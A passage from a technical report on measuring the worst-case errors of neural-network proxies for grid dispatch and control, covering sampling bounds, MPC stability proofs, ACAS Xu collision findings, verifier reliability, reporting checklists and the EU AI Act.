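The method assumes that the calibration inputs and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this assumption, but *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) notes that time series require an adapted method.

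*Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) explains that the guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. This is why it looks stronger than the result in section 2. On average over datasets, a new violation exceeds the largest of n earlier ones with probability at most 1/(n + 1). For a single dataset, we can say with 95% confidence only that this probability is at most about 3/n. An engineer who calibrates once and then runs the proxy for a year should use 3/n.

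Failures can still cluster (section 2). A proxy that exceeds its limit in 1% of all cases could exceed it in 24% of cases in one particular hour of the day. Calibrating each hour separately avoids the problem but requires enough samples for every hour. *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) also calibrates by group, to obtain a guarantee specific to truly feasible cases.

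### Quantiles and tail averages

A 99% quantile is the level that the violation stays at or below in 99% of cases. It is the same whether the violations in the other 1% are slightly larger or a thousand times larger. A tail average takes their size into account. If q(β) is the quantile at level β, the average over the worst share τ of inputs is

T(τ) = (1/τ) ∫ q(β) dβ, with β from 1 − τ to 1.

On a dataset, this is the mean of the largest τn violations. Both measures need representative samples, and enough of them in the tail. For example, the worst 0.1% of 5,000 samples is only five cases.

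Samples alone can't give an upper limit on a tail average, or even on the mean, because an unseen violation could be of any size. A certified upper bound V on the violation makes both limits possible. If violations occur with probability at most p, the mean violation is at most pV, and the average over the worst share τ of cases is at most pV/τ, as long as τ is at least p.

The ordinary set-point proxy for the 793-bus grid (section 5) had no generator violations in 5,000 tests and a certified bound of 3,886 MW. With 95% confidence, the probability of a violation under the test distribution is at most 0.0006, so the mean violation is at most 0.0006 × 3,886, or about 2.3 MW. The average over the worst 0.1% of inputs could still be about 2,300 MW.

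### Sampling rare failures

Plain sampling is slow when violations are rare. Birbil and Chi (2026), in *Local Violation Certification for Linear Predict-Then-Optimize Pipelines*, prove that any method based on independent draws needs samples in proportion to 1/ν to detect a violation rate of ν. For an error probability of 5%, their theorem requires at least 1.15/ν samples. With 1/ν samples, the chance of seeing at least one violation is about 63%.

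Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution in which failures are more common, then corrects for this with weights. Let π(x) be the density of inputs in operation and ρ(x) the density used for sampling. The estimate is

ν ≈ (1/n) × the sum of π(x_i)/ρ(x_i) over the samples that violate a limit.

The engineer has to know π, and ρ must cover every region where failures occur. If ρ misses one, the estimate will be too low, with no warning. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) guards against this by mixing π into ρ. If half the samples come from π, no weight can exceed 2, and failures in unexpected places can still be sampled.

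Importance sampling can need far fewer cases than plain sampling. *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026), a study of landslide risk, estimates a failure probability of 0.00091 from 300 importance samples, with an interval from 0.00065 to 0.0012. Plain sampling would need roughly 50,000 cases for the same precision. The paper also draws four million plain samples from a faster approximate model and gets 0.00070, with an interval from 0.00068 to 0.00073. That interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only the sampling error and leaves out the error of the faster model.

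*Importance sampling the union of rare events* (Owen, Maximov and Chertkov, 2017) describes a method that samples only inputs that break at least one limit. For each sample, it picks a limit at random, in proportion to the probability that the limit is broken. It then draws an input that breaks that limit and counts the number S of limits the input breaks in total. The estimated probability that at least one limit is broken is the sum of the individual probabilities times the average of 1/S. For example, suppose two lines each overload with probability 0.001, and 40 out of 100 draws overload both. The average of 1/S is 0.8, so the estimate is 0.002 × 0.8 = 0.0016.

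On a linear grid model with normally distributed inputs and 5,772 limits, 10,000 samples were enough to estimate a probability below 10⁻²² with a relative standard error of about 0.24%. The formula holds for any set of limits, but it requires sampling inputs that violate a chosen limit, which is the difficult part for a neural network.

Birbil and Chi estimate the violation rate for a single decision without repeated sampling. In their setting, a linear formula predicts demand, a solver finds the cheapest dispatch, and forecast errors follow a normal distribution. Near the current forecast, the margin to a limit is then a linear function of the input, so the violation rate is approximately Φ(−d). Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function and d is the margin in standard deviations.

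The example has five generators, a forecast demand of 500 MW and emissions 19.5 tonnes below a legal cap. One standard deviation of forecast error changes emissions by about 9.8 tonnes, so the cap is d = 2.0 standard deviations away and the dispatch has a 2.3% probability of exceeding it. The method can also draw forecasts that cause a breach directly, without discarding any samples. Formulas show that breaches come almost entirely from high load rather than a change in renewable output, and that the average breach is 3.6 tonnes. If d were 5, plain sampling would need more than three million dispatch calculations, on average, to find one breach.

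A solver still makes every decision here, so this does not test a proxy. Birbil and Chi also point out that the formula no longer holds when the predictor is nonlinear. The calculation should still work for a ReLU proxy if the forecast errors are too small to switch any unit on or off, but with 150 ReLUs, even small errors may switch one.

### Two proxies, different rankings

Suppose proxy C exceeds a line limit by 2 MW on 10% of inputs, and proxy D exceeds it by 500 MW on one input in 10,000. Neither has any other violations.

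| Measure | Proxy C | Proxy D | Better proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean violation | 0.2 MW | 0.05 MW | D |
| Probability of any violation | 10% | 0.01% | D |
| Probability of more than 5 MW | 0% | 0.01% | C |
| 99.9% quantile | 2 MW | 0 MW | D |
| Average over the worst 5% | 2 MW | 1 MW | D |
| Average over the worst 1% | 2 MW | 5 MW | C |
| Worst case | 2 MW | 500 MW | C |

Raising the tolerance from zero to 5 MW reverses the ranking by failure rate, and the ranking by tail average changes when the tail is 2.5% of inputs. These values are exact, so more data would not settle the disagreement. In a real test, 1,000 random cases would also miss proxy D's violation about 90% of the time.

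With a dispatch every five minutes, proxy C would overload the line by 2 MW about 10,500 times a year, and proxy D would overload it by 500 MW about ten times. For a planning study in which each megawatt of overload has a fixed price, D is the better choice. An operator who sends the dispatch straight to the power stations should choose C, because a single 500 MW overload could cause a blackout.

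| Decision | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Estimating annual costs when harm is proportional to the violation | Mean violation |
| Planning how often a solver or an engineer has to step in | Failure rate above a stated tolerance, with a confidence limit |
| Setting a reserve that covers all but 1% of cases | Conformal limit or 99% quantile |
| Choosing between proxies when large violations are costly but recoverable | Tail average |
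| Checking a target such as 10⁻⁶ | Failure probability from importance sampling |
| Approving a proxy when one large violation is unacceptable, or when someone may manipulate the inputs | Certified upper bound over a stated domain |

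## How is the worst case measured in control and collision avoidance?

A proxy that replaces a controller helps to determine its own later inputs. It steers a physical system, so every error moves the system to a slightly different state, which becomes the proxy's next input. A bad dispatch at 12:00, however, does not change the load at 12:05.

Many such proxies imitate model predictive control (MPC). At every time step, an MPC controller measures the state of the system, solves an optimisation problem to find the best sequence of actions over the next N steps, and applies only the first action.

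The solver may take longer than one step. In the simulated chemical reactor of *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, a step lasts 0.1 seconds, but the solver took 0.71 seconds on average. A neural network trained on the solver's actions took 3 milliseconds.

### Why the largest error matters

Consider a system with a single number x as its state and a target of zero. Without control, x grows by 10% per step, and an action u between −1 and 1 can push it back:

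next x = 1.1x + u.

At x = 9.5, the best action is −1, which brings x down to 9.45. If a network outputs 0 instead, x rises to 10.45. From then on, x grows by more than 1 per step before the action is applied, so no action can bring it back. The network could be perfect at all other states, with an average error of almost zero, and still lose control of every run that passes through 9.5.

A limit on the worst-case error prevents this. At x = 9, the best action moves x to 8.9, so an error of up to 0.1 still keeps x within 9. An operator who accepts a smaller range, with x kept within 5, can tolerate an error of up to 0.5.

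The general argument compares the network's action f(x) with the MPC controller's action κ(x). Suppose they differ by at most η at every state.

1. The network's action is the MPC action plus an error of at most η. The system therefore behaves as if the MPC controller were in charge and a small disturbance changed its actions.
2. Suppose an error of η in the action moves the next state by at most L_u·η, and a difference between two states grows by at most a factor L_x per step. After n steps, the real state is then within L_u·η·(1 + L_x + … + L_xⁿ⁻¹) of the planned state.
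3. A robust MPC controller tightens the limits on step n of its plan by this distance. If the plan meets the tightened limits, the real system meets the original ones.
4. With a suitable condition on the end of the plan, a feasible plan also exists at the next step, despite the error. The argument can then start again from the new state.
5. The cost of the plan falls from step to step until the system is in a small region around its target. The size of this region depends on η.

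If the error exceeds η even once, the fourth step no longer guarantees a feasible plan, however small the average error is. The proof then no longer applies, although the system may still stay within its limits.

Tolerating a larger error makes the controller more cautious. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) allows an error of 3 newtons in the thrust of a simulated drone, out of a 60-newton range. By the 29th step of the plan, the constraint tightening has cut the permitted range of altitudes by 31% and the range of vertical speeds by 37%.

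The tolerance also depends on how the engineer designs the robust controller. For the chemical reactor, an older design would have allowed an error of at most 10⁻⁴¹, which no network could realistically meet. The 2018 design allows 0.0051, or about 0.26% of the action's range.

### Sampling whole runs

The 2018 study checked this limit by simulation. It drew random starting states, let the network control the reactor until it was close to its target, and compared the network's action with the solver's at every step. Each run counted as one sample.

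The error stayed within 0.0051 throughout 99.87% of 34,980 runs. By Hoeffding's inequality (section 7), we can be 99% confident that the network keeps the reactor stable and within its limits from at least 99% of starting states. An exact binomial calculation on the same data would raise that share of starting states to about 99.8%.

But about 45 runs exceeded the limit, so this network does not satisfy the worst-case condition. The study's guarantee covers how often a run succeeds from a random starting state. An operator who always starts the reactor from the same state could be using one from which the run exceeds the limit.

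### Computing the largest error exactly

Schwan, Jones and Kuhn (2022), in *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, compute the worst-case error over all states with a mixed-integer linear program (MILP). Their method requires a linear system and a quadratic cost, so that the optimality conditions of the model predictive control (MPC) problem can be written into the MILP with one binary variable for each inequality. The solver then searches for the state at which f(x) and κ(x) differ most.

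They tested this on a model of a DC-DC power converter, which changes one voltage into another. The state is a current and a voltage, and the action is the share of time a switch is on. They designed a robust MPC controller to tolerate an error of 0.1 and trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units on 5,000 of its decisions. The network's worst-case error was 0.073, which is below 0.1, so the network respects the limits from every state at which the robust problem has a solution.

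For an ordinary MPC controller, with no built-in tolerance, Schwan and colleagues trained a different kind of network. Its worst-case error was 0.24, at zero current and 6.79 volts, close to the 7-volt upper limit. They proved stability with a second calculation, because the worst-case error alone does not establish it. This calculation checks that the optimal cost of the MPC problem falls at every step under the network's actions. In an earlier hardware test, the network ran on a cheap microcontroller 10,000 times a second and needed at most 27.5 microseconds per decision.

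The second calculation can succeed where a limit on the error is too strict. In another example, an older method required a worst-case error below 0.167 to prove that the system ends up near its target, and below 0.001 to prove that it converges to it. The larger networks met the first requirement, but none met the second. Checking the cost directly proved convergence for most networks, including some very small ones.

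Schwan and colleagues criticise sampling because the 2018 study took about 500 hours to reach a probability of only 99%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the 500 hours include generating 1.6 million training examples, which would take about 315 hours at 0.71 seconds each. The reactor is also nonlinear, so the MILP could not represent its MPC controller exactly. The MILP also slows down as the network grows (section 3), and a longer planning horizon adds binary variables.

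### Covering the states with training points

Alsmeier and colleagues avoid both random tests and a MILP. They place training points so densely that every state is within a distance δ of one. If the network's error at the training points is at most ε₀, and the MPC action and the network's output change by at most L_MPC and L_NN per unit of distance, the error at any state is at most

ε₀ + (L_MPC + L_NN)·δ.

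They applied this to a simulated reactor with four concentrations as its state and allowed an error of 0.05, a tenth of the action's range. With ε₀ = 0.01, L_MPC = 3.15 and L_NN = 3.5, the distance δ had to be 0.006, which required 6,417,883 training points. In 16,000 test decisions, the largest error was 0.00086, about 1/58 of the bound. The network was about 35 times as fast as the solver.

The weak point is L_MPC. The network's own constant comes from a formula, but Alsmeier and colleagues estimated L_MPC as the largest slope of the MPC action at 10,000 states, which is only a lower bound. Because the error at the training points was only 0.0014, the bound of 0.05 would still hold if the true L_MPC were 4.59, which is 46% above the estimate. Someone still has to prove that L_MPC is no higher than that. The proof of the bound also requires a nearby training point in the same region of smooth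 behaviour, which the distance condition does not ensure.

The number of training points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Halving δ would take 16 times as many points for this reactor, and about 10³⁰ times as many for a proxy with 99 loads.

### The reachable states are the domain

An engineer chooses a grid proxy's input domain before testing, but a controller's domain depends on the network itself, because it has to include every state that the system can reach under the network's control. Records of a solver controlling the system may be poor training data for the same reason. A good controller keeps the system away from dangerous states, so the records contain few examples of how to recover from them.

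Robust MPC solves this by using the set of states that have a feasible plan as the domain. If the error stays within η on the whole set, the system never leaves it, so the engineer can ignore all other states.

When there is no robust controller to imitate, an engineer can calculate the reachable states step by step. Li and colleagues show how α,β-CROWN can bound the next state for a whole box of current states. This gives another box, which becomes the starting point for the next step. Each bound is loose, and the looseness carries over to the next one. If every step made the box 10% too wide, after 20 steps it would be almost seven times as wide as it should be.

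The calculation can also run backwards, from the unsafe states to the states that lead to them. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) combines both directions. To rule out a crash, the backward calculation must include every state that might lead to one, even if it also includes some that don't. To prove that the system reaches its goal, it must include only states that are certain to get there. The backward direction is harder because it has to trace sets of states back through the network.

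### ACAS Xu: safe answers, unsafe sequences

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Every second, it advises the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that there is no conflict. Its designers computed the best advice for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes even when reduced by a factor of about 180, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 neural networks, with 300 ReLUs each, to reproduce the table in about a thousandth of the space.

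These networks became a standard test for verification. Researchers used Reluplex, an early verifier, to check ten properties of the networks over whole regions of inputs. One property is that the system advises a turn whenever the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. A proof of this covers infinitely many inputs, but only one piece of advice at a time, so it doesn't show that a sequence of advice avoids a collision.

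Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the sequences. They worked backwards in one-second steps from every possible collision, defined as two aircraft at the same altitude less than 500 feet apart. To make this manageable, they rounded the state to a grid before running the network. They then replayed any collision they found, using the original networks without rounding.

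The first real collisions usually appeared within a minute. Bak and Tran had assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, so departures from these conditions cannot be the cause. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −180° to 180°. These two values mean the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range.

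Some of the collisions may come from the system's design rather than the compression. In one collision, the system advised a turn as soon as the intruder came within its range of about 60,000 feet, but the aircraft was too slow to get out of the way. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range for such cases.

They also ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations for each of two kinds of encounter. The table compares the results with those of the backward search.

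| Encounter | Average collisions per batch | Fastest own aircraft in a simulated collision | Fastest in a collision found by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same altitude throughout | 17.07 | 452 feet per second | 882 feet per second |
| Different altitudes at first | 0.07 | 343 feet per second | 964 feet per second |

For aircraft that start at different altitudes, a single batch of 1.5 million simulations would find no collision about 93% of the time. The search shows that faster aircraft are also at risk, although the simulations suggest that only slow ones are.

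Bak and Tran proved safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases, but it applies only to the version that rounds its inputs, and it checks for collisions only once a second. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, they again found that the original networks could lead to a collision.

### Storing the known errors

Later work also tried to correct the networks. A "Safety Net" pairs a network with a small table of the inputs at which the network is wrong. The system checks the table first and runs the network only if the input isn't there. An earlier study of ACAS Xu divided part of the input space into 304,000 boxes and used verifiers to check whether the network agreed with the original table throughout each box. Any box for which the verifiers couldn't prove agreement went into the small table.

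Christensen and colleagues applied the idea to two simplified, open-source systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They ran the networks at every grid point of the original tables, about 2.2 million for turns and 36 million for climbs and descents. In the best designs, the networks gave the right advice at 97% or more of the points, and the small tables supplied the rest. The complete system was almost 1,000 times smaller than the original table for turns, and more than 10 times smaller for climbs and descents.

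Testing every point on a finite grid gives the exact worst case for that grid, which here is zero errors. But an aircraft is almost never on a grid point, and between points the network can still give different advice from the table. The earlier study's boxes cover these gaps. Rounding every input to the nearest grid point, as in Bak and Tran's safe version, would also close them, but the system would then ignore any difference smaller than the grid spacing.

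Perfect agreement with the table also does not prove that the aircraft will avoid a collision, because the table's own advice might lead to one. Proving that the aircraft avoids collisions again requires checking whole sequences.

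## What should an evaluation report before a proxy replaces a solver?

An evaluation should let someone who did not train the proxy decide whether to rely on it. The nine items below are in the order an engineer would produce them. The input domain comes first because an engineer who chooses it after seeing the results can leave out inputs where the proxy failed.

### What to report, and why

1. The input domain, with evidence that it covers operation. State the range of each load, any limit on how far the loads can drift apart, and which lines and generators are in service. Then give the share of past operating records that falls inside. No certificate applies to the rest, so the solver has to handle it.
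2. The sampling method. State the distribution, the number of cases and whether anyone used them to choose the network. Count separately the discarded cases that have no feasible solution and those on which the solver merely failed, because the proxy still has to answer the latter in service.
3. Every constraint, in physical units, before and after repair. Leaving one out can hide an error that clipping has moved there (section 4). The figures before repair show how much the repair layer has to correct. If a constraint holds by construction, give the condition this depends on, such as enough total capacity.
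4. The mean violation, the share of infeasible cases and the dataset maximum. These describe ordinary operation, which the worst case does not. Say whether each maximum is over constraints, cases or both, and give the tolerance above which a case counts as infeasible.
5. The worst input found by search, with the method, the number of starting points and the running time. A search can rule out a bad proxy in minutes, before anyone spends hours on a proof.
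6. The certified upper bound, with the solver's final status, the time limit and the remaining gap. Without the status, a reader can't tell an exact worst case from the best figure at the time-out.
7. The worst inputs themselves, re-run through the original model. The deployed network shows whether the violation is real. The full AC equations show whether a simplified model hid a larger one, and the solver shows whether a feasible decision existed.
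8. Results for several training seeds, which set the random starting weights. The spread between them shows how much the worst case could change at the next retraining. Klamkin and colleagues also ask researchers to say how often a model would need retraining in practice.
9. The fallback rule, how often it calls the solver, and the longest time for a single answer. Give the rate for the worst hour or day as well as the average. Klamkin and colleagues recommend the maximum time especially for methods with a correction loop or a built-in solver, because their running times vary.

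The ninth item should also include how often the fallback fails. *PFΔ* tested a conventional power flow solver that started every case from the same standard guess. It converged on 95.2% of the test cases for a 57-bus grid, 65.7% for a 118-bus grid and 43.4% for a 500-bus grid. A better starting guess would probably raise these rates, but an operator needs the rate for the solver and settings that will be used.

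### The same grid, described differently

The first item should also specify how the data describe the grid. Section 1 mentioned a model whose answer changed when researchers renumbered the buses. In *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*, Peng and Jagadeesan Nair (2026) compared predictions before and after 13 kinds of change that leave the electrical problem the same, such as registering one generator as two smaller ones at the same bus.

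Each of the 17 models and processing pipelines tested gave a different answer for at least six kinds of change. With a tolerance a thousand times looser, each still failed for at least four. Fifteen of the 17 had random weights, so their results show only that the design doesn't guarantee consistency. The other two were trained, publicly released models, and training had not removed any of their failures.

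If a proxy's answer changes when the same grid is described differently, the new answer may still be feasible, because an AC-OPF problem can have several feasible solutions. But a certificate computed for one description doesn't cover another. For a single grid, the simplest remedy is a preprocessing step that always puts the buses in the same order and uses the same reference bus. Otherwise, the certificate's domain has to include every description the proxy might receive.

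Peng and Jagadeesan Nair trained four models on re-described copies of a 500-bus grid. This lowered the 95th-percentile constraint violation for all four, but every prediction was still infeasible. Most of the largest improvement in consistency came from a mismatch between the GPU and CPU numerical routines. An evaluation should therefore use the same hardware and software as the deployed proxy.

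### A sample report

The proxy in this report is invented, and so are all its figures. The operator tolerates line overloads of up to 10 MW.

| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Proxy | "Proxy E", a DC-OPF network with 150 ReLUs for a grid with 99 loads, followed by clipping and proportional rebalancing |
| Input domain | Each load between 60% and 100% of its maximum and within 5 percentage points of a common factor; all lines in service; fixed bus order. Contains 99.7% of three years of five-minute load records |
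| Samples | 20,000 independent draws from the domain, made after the choice of network. Another 130 draws discarded as infeasible; no solver failures |
| Before repair | Largest power imbalance 212 MW; largest generator violation 65 MW |
| Generators and power balance after repair | No violation for any input, because capacity exceeds demand throughout the domain |
| Line overloads after repair | Largest overload per case averages 0.02 MW; 1.2% of cases have an overload; none exceeds 10 MW; dataset maximum 6.1 MW |
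| Worst input found by search | 8.3 MW, from 1,000 starting points in 20 minutes |
| Certified upper bound | 31 MW; time limit reached after 5 hours; remaining gap 22.7 MW |
| Worst input re-run | Deployed network: 8.3 MW. AC power flow: 9.1 MVA, no voltage violation. Solver: a dispatch without overloads exists |
| Training seeds | Upper bounds of 31, 38, 45, 52 and 112 MW for five networks; the first is Proxy E |
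| Fallback | Solver handles inputs outside the domain and all line outages: 0.8% of past intervals, at most 61 of the 288 in one day |

These figures justify reporting that, with all lines in service, no input in the stated domain makes Proxy E overload a line by more than 31 MW in the DC model.

None of the 20,000 tests of Proxy E produced a line overload above 10 MW, so with 95% confidence, at most 0.015% of inputs from the sampling distribution cause one. This does not justify the claim that Proxy E never overloads a line by more than 10 MW. The search also found no such overload, but the proof only rules out overloads above 31 MW.

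The engineer chose the network with the lowest upper bound of the five. The proof still holds for that network regardless of how the engineer chose it. The engineer drew the 20,000 test samples afterwards, for the reason given in section 2. One of the other seeds gave 112 MW, so a retrained Proxy E could be much worse.

### A decision rule

Let T be the tolerance, L the largest violation found at any input, by sampling or search, and U the certified upper bound on the violation. The rule applies to each constraint separately, after subtracting any violation that no decision could have avoided (section 7).

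| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| U ≤ T | Accept the proxy for this constraint and domain |
| L > T | Reject it; one input is enough |
| L ≤ T < U | Undecided; keep the solver or a check on each answer |

The operator has to set T before the test. An article in IEEE Power & Energy Magazine (2022) suggests, as an example, that a proxy's solutions should exceed no limit by more than 1% and cost at most 1% more than the optimum. On a line rated at 1,000 MW, the first condition would allow an overload of 10 MW.

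At a tolerance of 1%, the 300-bus proxy in the 2024 study by Nellikkath and colleagues (section 4) passes on line overloads, because the upper bound is zero, but fails on power balance, where the worst imbalance is 14.39% of maximum load. An operator should therefore reject it. For the 793-bus grid's ordinary set-point proxy (section 5), the result on generator limits is undecided, because no violation occurred in testing but the upper bound is far above any reasonable tolerance.

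The result for proxy E is also undecided, because 10 MW lies between 8.3 and 31 MW. The remedy that needs the least computation is to calculate the line flows for every answer, which takes one matrix multiplication in DC-OPF, and call the solver if an overload exceeds 10 MW. When no solver can finish in time, the engineer can run the verifier for longer or retrain the network with a worst-case penalty.

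Another option is to divide the domain. If the verifier can prove the 10 MW limit for common factors up to 88%, the proxy can handle those inputs and the solver the rest. An engineer can also narrow the domain after a rejection, but the report should then give the results for both domains and the new fallback rate. Otherwise, a reader won't know that the proxy failed on inputs the operator originally wanted to cover.

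### When the verifier is wrong

The acceptance rule assumes that U is correct, but verifiers are programs and can contain mistakes. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) tested verifiers on 225 problems with known answers. The task in each is to decide whether a classifier assigns the same class to every input in a small region, and the correct answer is always yes. For example, some of the networks start with a layer that maps every input in the region to the same point, so the rest of the network can be very complicated without changing the correct answer.

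| Verifier | Correct proofs | False counterexamples | Time-out or unknown | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Troxell and colleagues attribute many of the eight false counterexamples to rounding tolerances. Some appeared when the region was 99.9% of the largest size that would leave the answer unchanged. The known answers also vary in certainty, because 31 come from a MILP solver and another 22 come from a numerical search that found no counterexample. A verifier that disagrees with a known answer in a very close case could therefore be right.

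A false proof is more dangerous than a false counterexample, which does little harm because running the network on the reported input exposes it. A false proof comes with no input to check. Troxell and colleagues found a bug that produced false proofs when they tested problems with real counterexamples. The affected verifier, which they don't name, received a list of conditions and had to report a counterexample if any of them could occur, but one of its routines returned the result for only the last condition. The developers have since fixed the bug.

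Evaluating a grid proxy often means checking whether any of 372 line-flow limits can be broken. The bug could hide a real overload on the first line because the last line was safe. Testing only on problems where the correct answer is "safe" cannot reveal this mistake.

An engineer can check a verifier for errors by using a known violation. Proxy E has an input that causes an overload of 8.3 MW, so a verifier that certifies an upper bound of 8 MW must be wrong. This test is worth repeating with the overloaded line at the beginning, middle and end of the list. Any violation above the upper bound that is found later in the same domain, including in service, also disproves the certificate.

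A second verifier helps, but agreement between verifiers is weaker evidence than a known answer. According to Troxell and colleagues, the annual verification competition settles some disagreements by majority vote. If no verifier finds a valid counterexample, the competition treats the property as true.

The proof should also cover the number format the network will run in. Near 1,000 MW, the standard 32-bit format stores numbers in steps of about 0.00006 MW. The steps are 0.5 MW in the common 16-bit format and 4 MW in bfloat16, another 16-bit format. A proof for the 32-bit network therefore doesn't cover a 16-bit copy made later to save time. Even with 32 bits, rounding errors can add up over several layers, so it is sensible to require an upper bound slightly below the tolerance.

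### What current benchmarks score

Benchmarks for grid models cover parts of the first four items. Besides those already discussed, *OPFData* (Lovett, Zgubič and colleagues, 2024) provides datasets of 300,000 solved AC-OPF cases each. *Scaling Laws of Machine Learning for Optimal Power Flow* (2026) studies how results change with more data and computation, and measures violation with the same kind of average as ML-OPF-Bench.

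| Source | Violation figures | Test inputs |
|---|---|---|
| *PFΔ* | Mean and maximum power mismatch | 6,000 feasible cases and 600 close to infeasible for most grids |
| Klamkin and colleagues | Mean, standard deviation and maximum by constraint group; share violated; total; distance to feasibility | 20% of the feasible cases |
| Lovett and colleagues | None; data only | 15,000 feasible cases per dataset |
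| Jin and colleagues | Root of summed squares, averaged over cases | Grid layouts seen and unseen in training |
| Liu and colleagues | Largest violation per case, averaged over cases | 1,000 cases |
| *Scaling Laws of Machine Learning for Optimal Power Flow* | Largest violation per case, averaged over cases | Held-out cases |

None of these figures requires a search for bad inputs or a certified upper bound. The recommendations of Klamkin and colleagues come closest to the third and fourth items. *PFΔ* is strongest on difficult inputs, because its tests include the loss of up to two lines or generators and cases at the limit of what the grid can carry. Its experiments also include three training runs of each model. But it tests power flow models, not optimisation proxies, so its main measure is the power mismatch rather than whether line or voltage limits hold.

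Lovett and colleagues also include the loss of a line or generator, but they scale each load independently by 20% either way, so total demand hardly varies between their cases (section 2).

Adding a search for bad inputs would take little computation on a small grid. In Parker's search on a 14-bus grid (section 5), a successful run took 14 or 92 seconds on average, depending on its goal. Parker scored the results with the power mismatch measure from *PFΔ*. The mean was 0.016 on the training data and 0.3 on the inputs from the search, almost 20 times as high. Searches on larger grids would take longer, but a benchmark could publish the bad inputs for each model so that others can start from them.

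Good benchmark results may also not carry over to a heavily loaded grid, as the tests by Liu and colleagues showed (section 2). An operator therefore has to repeat the first four items on the intended domain.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but doesn't define that level by a number. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, developers must declare in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics they used. The systems should also be resilient to errors and faults and protected against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail.

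None of this requires developers to report a worst-case violation or a certified upper bound, so they could apparently meet the duty to declare accuracy by reporting an average error. *Article 15* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for measuring accuracy and robustness, so more specific methods may follow. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in the robustness provisions.

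Article 15 may not apply to a given grid proxy. The high-risk category for critical infrastructure includes "safety components" in the management and operation of the electricity supply. Recital 55 of the Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, describes these as systems that directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in its *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, calls the category a "narrow gateway" under the Commission's draft guidelines because a system must meet several conditions.

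A proxy used only to find cheaper dispatches in a planning study probably falls outside the high-risk category, while one used to screen planned dispatches for dangerous overloads is more likely to belong in it. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives a fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing centre as an example of a high-risk system, but that example doesn't settle how dispatch proxies should be classified.

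The duties for critical infrastructure take effect on 2 December 2027, after an amendment of 8 July 2026 postponed them (Bayern Innovativ, *EU Postpones AI Regulations for Critical Infrastructure*). Even once they apply, an operator who wants a certified worst-case figure will have to ask the developer for one.
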